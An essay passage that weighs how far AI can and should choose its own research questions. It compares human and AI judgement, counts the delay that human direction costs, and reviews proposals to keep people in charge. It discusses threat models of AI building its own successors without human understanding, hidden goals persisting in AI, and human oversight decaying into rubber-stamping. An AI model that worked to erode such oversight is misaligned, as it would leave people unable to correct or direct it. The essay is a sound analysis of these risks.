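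Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI's main weakness is turning a known problem into a workable approach, not finding the problem. This contradicts the usual view that people should keep choosing the questions because AI already handles the methods. It also seems to conflict with *TasteVal*, where the best models designed experiments more efficiently than experts did. Some of the difference must come from the models and some from the task. *TasteVal* gave its researchers a score after every experiment, while Zhong's agents had to commit to a plan without trying anything.

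The largest study of AI hypotheses covers the natural and social sciences. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, extracted the central puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints and had 26 models propose hypotheses to explain it. They then invited the preprints' authors to rate some of the hypotheses. A total of 6,749 scientists took part, and the study used 25,139 sets of their ratings.

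The models almost never proposed that an expected effect was absent. People rarely did either, in only 0.8% of papers, but in 91% of those papers no model made a similar proposal. Such a hypothesis may keep a field from spending years on something that isn't there. In other respects the models did better than *IdeaTaste* might suggest. Hypotheses from reasoning models were as varied as people's, perhaps because different scientists had posed the puzzles the models started from.

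The scientists rated only the AI's hypotheses, not their own, so the study can't show whose were better. It does show some biases people would bring to choosing. The scientists preferred hypotheses close to their own work, even though they found these less novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue AI hypotheses, though they rated them no lower. If scientists like these had to approve every AI proposal, their biases would probably lead them to reject some good ones.

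### Can AI tell a good proposal from a bad one?

An AI that chose its own questions would also have to reject most of its ideas, and AI judges have been poor at this. In Bao and colleagues' study, the judges gave nearly everything a fairly good score, while scientists marked weak ideas harshly. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, in one case by 6.7 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale. These results call for some caution about Anthropic's test, in which one copy of Claude judged another, although that judge clearly preferred the humans when they had chosen well.

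*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports that AI judges could give proposals scores close to a human panel's average and still rank them in the wrong order. They agreed with the panel's ranking less than individual human reviewers did. This matters for funding because choosing between projects depends much more on their ranking than on their scores.

These studies mostly used older models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested newer models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. It estimated that another researcher would agree with those answers 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models scored close to chance.

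The human figure is high partly because of how Baig and colleagues built the test. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% after they had talked and the team kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. The final 92 pairs also had large gaps in scores. People therefore beat AI at recognising the cases on which people agree. In the many cases where people disagree, it is unclear who is right or whether the choice matters much. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought this gave neither them nor the models enough time to form a considered opinion.

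Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Choosing between such proposals is closer to problem-setting than choosing between two answers to the same question. When both proposals addressed the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

Training may close much of this gap. After Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, it predicted a scientist's preferences better than another reviewer could. A laboratory could use such a model to screen thousands of AI-generated proposals before a person reads any. But a model trained on scientists' preferences has presumably also learned to favour familiar ideas.

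### What human direction adds

Even if AI could choose questions as well as people, people might still improve its work by telling it clearly what they want. In a test close to this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems and gave the models only a general description of the goal. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. Still, a clear statement of what counts as an answer may be worth as much as twice the computing power. People supply that statement when they set problems well, though an AI pursuing its own question would not need to be told what it was looking for.

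Human direction could matter more over a long series of discoveries. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model AI research as a loop in which a system generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass and trains on them. Let M be the probability that the next candidate is both correct and new. If a person's guidance changes this probability to M′, and discoveries are rare enough that duplicates hardly matter, then

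gain from human help = (M′/M) × (gain from better checking) × (gain from human ideas).

Only the first factor, and perhaps the third, concerns problem-setting. If guidance raises the chance of a discovery from 1% to 3% per candidate, the first factor is 3, and people could slow the process threefold without reducing the number of discoveries. The factor would be less than one if people sent the system to search in the wrong place.

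Guidance can also let the system make a discovery it would never have reached alone. In the model, a system that trains on its own successes may become ever more likely to repeat them, until it has almost no chance of trying something different. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that mixing in a fixed, broader source of ideas prevents this, but the system still can't find anything outside that source. A person can add to the source by suggesting a new direction.

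The model has no data behind it, but Si, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026) saw something similar in practice. They had AI systems propose ways to improve language-model training, ran the ideas automatically and had the systems learn from the results. Training a system on the results improved its average idea but not its best one, because it settled on simple ideas. When the systems instead searched by building on ideas that had worked, progress often stopped early. This is a serious limitation, because the best idea usually matters more in research than the average one. But nobody intervened when the systems got stuck, so the results aren't evidence that a person would have done better.

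### Predicting what will work and deciding what matters

Each of these studies had to define a good choice. Jaffe and Sherburn, like Wen and colleagues, used scores on a fixed problem. Baig and colleagues used researchers' preferences, and Zhong and colleagues used what researchers went on to publish. A model could get a perfect score on a fixed problem without being able to identify which problems deserve attention. It could also match researchers' preferences or publications perfectly by imitating them, including their fashions and mistakes, and it would lose marks for choosing an important question that everyone else had missed.

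Other work has tried to address importance more directly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training models on feedback from the research community to recognise and propose ideas with high potential impact. This should teach a model what other researchers will find interesting, which is useful but isn't quite the same as what they ought to work on. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), models chose between the next step that a paper's authors recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. The study counted disagreement with the authors as a different preference, not an error. Different models shared some of these preferences, so if AI chose the questions, it might consistently push research in directions that current researchers would not have picked.

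That approach seems right, because how much an answer matters depends partly on what people value, and no experiment will settle that. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a drug for baldness has a 40% chance of working and a drug for blindness has a 20% chance. If it chose by the odds alone, it would pick the baldness drug. Someone who thinks curing blindness is worth ten times as much should pick the blindness drug, which has five times the expected value. But that person still needs the forecast, because if the blindness drug had only a 2% chance, the baldness drug would be the better choice even by their own values.

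## Is the cost high enough to push humans out of problem-setting?

A laboratory might accept a two-week delay until a rival finds a way to avoid it. Some writers conclude that people will lose the job of choosing questions, whether or not anyone wants that, because whoever keeps them in that job will fall behind.

### The argument from competition

The best-known version of this argument is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers, while an agent AI acts on its own. Branwen expects agents to win for two reasons.

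One argument for removing people is economic and rests on Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs to reach a decision, speeding up the rest can never make the system more than twice as fast, which is a severe disadvantage in high-frequency trading. Because the gain from removing the person grows as the AI improves, it may eventually make economic sense to use an AI that is worse than the person in many respects but much faster or cheaper.

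Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data and experiments learns more than one that works with whatever people supply. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games and became superhuman only after it played against itself. If research works the same way, an AI that cannot choose will do worse work as well as slower work. But most of Branwen's examples concern choices made in pursuit of a fixed goal, such as AlphaGo's choice of moves in a game that people had selected.

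Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, made a similar case from experience in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he had spent months adjusting the training of a GPT-2 language model by hand, and an agent running for one night found improvements he had overlooked. He concluded that where success can be measured objectively, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck", and that researchers at the leading companies trust their intuition too much.

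*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agents ran 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes. If someone had spent ten minutes choosing each experiment, the choices alone would have taken 117 hours. If each experiment had waited a day for a decision, the work would have taken almost two years.

Nobody who wants results at that pace can approve every experiment. But Karpathy still decided what the agents should improve and how to measure it, so his example supports handing over control of the experiments while humans still choose the question. He also expects AI to improve less smoothly where success is hard to measure ("Anything that feels softer is, like, worse"), and few parts of research are harder to measure than deciding which problems matter.

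### When a slow choice loses the race

Competition will push people out of problem-setting only if the delay they cause is large, rivals refuse to accept it, and most of the reward goes to whoever is fastest.

By the rough estimates above, a company doing AI research would progress 6%, 11% or 41% faster if AI also set the direction, depending on how much AI had already sped up its researchers. If two companies were otherwise identical, the one that kept people in charge of direction would need another 22, 40 or 150 days after a year to reach the point its rival had reached. The gap could grow faster than that, because each company would use its better models to build the next ones.

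How much a 40-day gap matters depends on the field. In high-frequency trading, a firm that lagged by even a tiny fraction of that could not compete. A mathematician who proves a theorem 40 days after someone else gets much less credit for it. A patient who receives a drug 40 days late usually gets most of the benefit, although the company that sells it may have lost the patent. In AI development the lead itself is valuable, and Anthropic warns that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". That warning is about pausing, but a company that runs slower than its rivals has the same problem to a lesser degree.

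Rivals may have to accept the delay if the law requires it. Branwen concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and unusual situations could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

Companies sometimes copy costly practices even when no law requires it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of hiring. Based on it, rivals might plausibly accept a delay of a few weeks a year, but hardly one of five months.

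### Keeping the direction and delegating the rest

A company under pressure can also let people make fewer decisions instead of none. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that competition will lead people to hand AI the tactical decisions that reward speed, such as launching a defensive missile or making a trade. In long-term strategy, he argues, quality matters more than speed. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest several excellent options, so leaders would benefit from its judgement and still make the choice.

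Strategies that people choose slowly can still allow fast responses. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades but which provides for immediate retaliation. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because handing over decisions at higher levels brings greater risks and smaller benefits.

By this standard, choosing a field of research is strategic, and choosing the next of Karpathy's 700 experiments is tactical. Choosing a project used to be strategic, but it becomes more tactical as projects come to take days instead of years. So the competition argument may be right about who chooses projects in fast fields but wrong about who sets the goals those projects serve.

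Drexler also thinks that human oversight need not slow the improvement of AI itself, because people can guide and monitor research without taking part in the fast loop in which AI systems develop better algorithms. Drexler offers no figures for this. The claim seems plausible when the goal is stable, such as making algorithms more efficient, and less so if people have to understand each advance before they can decide what to pursue next.

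In biomedicine, Drexler counts oversight as part of the task, since people have to decide how to spend money, what to test in living subjects and how to treat patients. AI could speed up these decisions by describing each research proposal's likely consequences for people and predicting their objections.

In Anthropic's second scenario for the future of AI development, AI does most of the work, but people still set research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people can then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks this is probably where things are heading. In its third scenario, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends largely on the supply of computing power.

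The second scenario leaves very little room for human work. Under Amdahl's law, each person can do 100 times as much only if direction and judging together made up no more than 1% of the original work. For 1,000 times as much, the limit is 0.1%. Anthropic itself puts direction at a single-digit percentage, so a 100-fold gain is barely possible and a 1,000-fold gain is not, unless people also learn to direct faster or extra execution makes up for less direction. The scenario also describes the amount of work done, and doing 100 times as much need not make any one line of research 100 times faster.

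### An AI with no agenda

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions with probabilities based on those theories. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a hidden goal to persist.

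To do research, the system would weigh competing theories and propose experiments likely to show which is right. People would run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat. This partly answers Branwen's point about intelligence, because the system selects informative experiments without being an agent. People would still have to choose the subject, because an experiment can be informative about something nobody needs to know.

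Bengio and colleagues say that such a system could help scientists "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", but they don't estimate by how much or compare the system with agents. The delay would depend on how many experiments people ran in each batch. If they ran Karpathy's 700 experiments in batches of 50 and took a day to start each batch, they would add two weeks to two days of work. People here run the experiments as well as choose the subject, so much of the delay would come from restricting what the AI can do.

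This design may be hard to maintain under competition. Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. A company that was falling behind could therefore remove the delay just by dropping a precaution, without inventing anything.

### If importance depends on people

Some researchers would object to calling human choice a cost. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that mathematical importance is a human judgement. True theorems are all equally true and most have no direct practical use, so their importance comes from the value people give them. AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*". Braverman thinks mathematicians should openly change what they reward now that proofs are easy to produce. That change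 would be fair, just as it would be fair for appraisers to mark down gold if someone invented alchemy.

If Braverman is right, the autonomous baseline has less of an advantage in pure mathematics than its speed suggests. It might produce theorems a hundred times faster, but they would add little value until people cared about some of them.

One possible reply, from The Transmitter, is that people will steer research only until AI knows better than they do which questions they want answered. An AI could then choose by human standards without asking anyone, much as a good librarian can pick a book for a regular reader. Braverman's argument shows whose values should count, but it doesn't show that people must apply them to every choice themselves. However, Braverman also says that mathematicians can serve as a reference point only while plenty of them actively do mathematics. If they stopped,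 they would have few mathematical interests left for an AI to predict.

The argument is harder to apply to a goal that everyone already shares, such as curing a disease. In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, Tan (2025) tries to extend it to such goals by treating science as a problem of dividing limited time, attention and money, and argues that these choices express human priorities. Even when the goal is to cure cancer, nobody can run every possible trial, so somebody has to choose which ones to run.

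But it doesn't follow that this somebody must be human. People could let AI forecast which drug will work and still settle the questions of value, such as how much risk to ask patients to take, or whether to help a few people a lot or many people a little.

Tan also objects that nobody can hold an AI accountable for its choices. That is true, but people can be held accountable for deciding to delegate. A research funder already answers for the choices of the committees it appoints.

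When people share a goal, delay also does harm that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In the average biomedical project described above, having people choose the problem added 3.7 months. If a disease kills 1,000 people a month, delaying a cure by that long means 3,700 more deaths. Human choice could still be justified, but only if it made a cure sufficiently more likely.

Tan also wants people to keep choosing among ideas, hypotheses and ways of carrying them out as the research unfolds. The argument from values supports this only for decisions that involve values.

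### A delay that some people want

In AI research, some people regard slower progress as a benefit. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, adding that "Progress will still seem fast". The November essay proposes a law that would stop a company that had trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities from using it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

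Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this so inadequate that he is almost speechless.

Two analyses estimate what the waits would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports projections by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model, so the agreement between the two analyses is not independent confirmation.

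| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, a company waiting to use its newest model keeps using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland says the uncertainty is high. The estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

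Human direction could slow AI research by a similar amount. After one year, the gaps of 22 and 40 days are close to the 14- to 37-day delays projected for the 14-day wait. The 150-day gap is about as long as the longest delay projected for the 60- to 90-day wait. These figures come from very different calculations, so only their rough size is comparable. But anyone who supports Amodei's waiting period has little reason to object to human problem-setting in AI research because of the delay. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, would presumably find both delays too short.

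The two delays have different effects, however. A legal waiting period delays every company it covers, so none of them loses ground to another, whereas a company that keeps people in charge of direction loses ground if its competitors don't do the same. A waiting period also gives evaluators time to test a finished model. The time researchers spend choosing the next experiment involves no such testing, though it may help them keep track of where the work is going.

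A national law also does not end competition between countries. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. He thinks this is far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

Amodei's reasons for delay also don't extend to the rest of science. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and waiting longer for those cures helps nobody. Governments could require human direction in AI research and still let medical researchers delegate as much as they like. Medicine would lose something even then, because better models would arrive later than they otherwise would.

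### In charge only in name

People can nearly always shorten the delay by deciding faster. Drexler suggests that a leader short of time could look through a menu of presumably excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". That would cut the measured delay from keeping humans in charge to seconds. But suppose an AI cuts 1,000 research ideas to three and a person picks one at a glance. The AI has narrowed the field 333-fold and the person threefold. A very short delay may therefore mean that people no longer make much of the decision.

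Branwen describes how humans can be pushed out gradually. The US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that the workload was turning its existing pilots into "rubberstamps". In advanced chess, where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. People now mainly prepare openings in advance.

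Chess players agree on what counts as winning, so a better program could take over almost all the decisions. Research goals leave more for people to decide. But a hurried reviewer can approve a project they would have rejected after an hour's thought, particularly if the AI's summary leaves out a drawback they would have cared about. Branwen also expects people to check an AI's answers less as they come to trust it, and to lose the skill they would need to correct it.

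A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show how carefully they review. Someone who approves 98 out of 100 proposals may be careless, or the proposals may be good. A laboratory could find out by occasionally inserting a proposal with a serious flaw and recording whether the reviewer notices. It could also ask people to write down what they want from the research before they see the AI's proposals. The human role is harder to reduce to a formality when people write the question themselves than when they approve an AI's proposals, unless they get the question from the AI too.

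It would also help to ask people for fewer decisions. In a 40-hour week, a person can approve 240 proposals at ten minutes each or spend a full day on each of five choices. The five choices get far more thought, and if each covers a large block of work, the machines stop for a person less often. Approving every hypothesis is slower and probably more superficial, so a laboratory doesn't have to trade speed against control here.

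Whoever makes the five choices must know enough to disagree with the AI. Partly for this reason, Braverman wants society to keep many mathematicians and mathematically trained people in government, industry and daily life, and calls this "defense in depth". It would require people to spend years learning to do work that AI can already do faster, and no estimate of delay includes those years.
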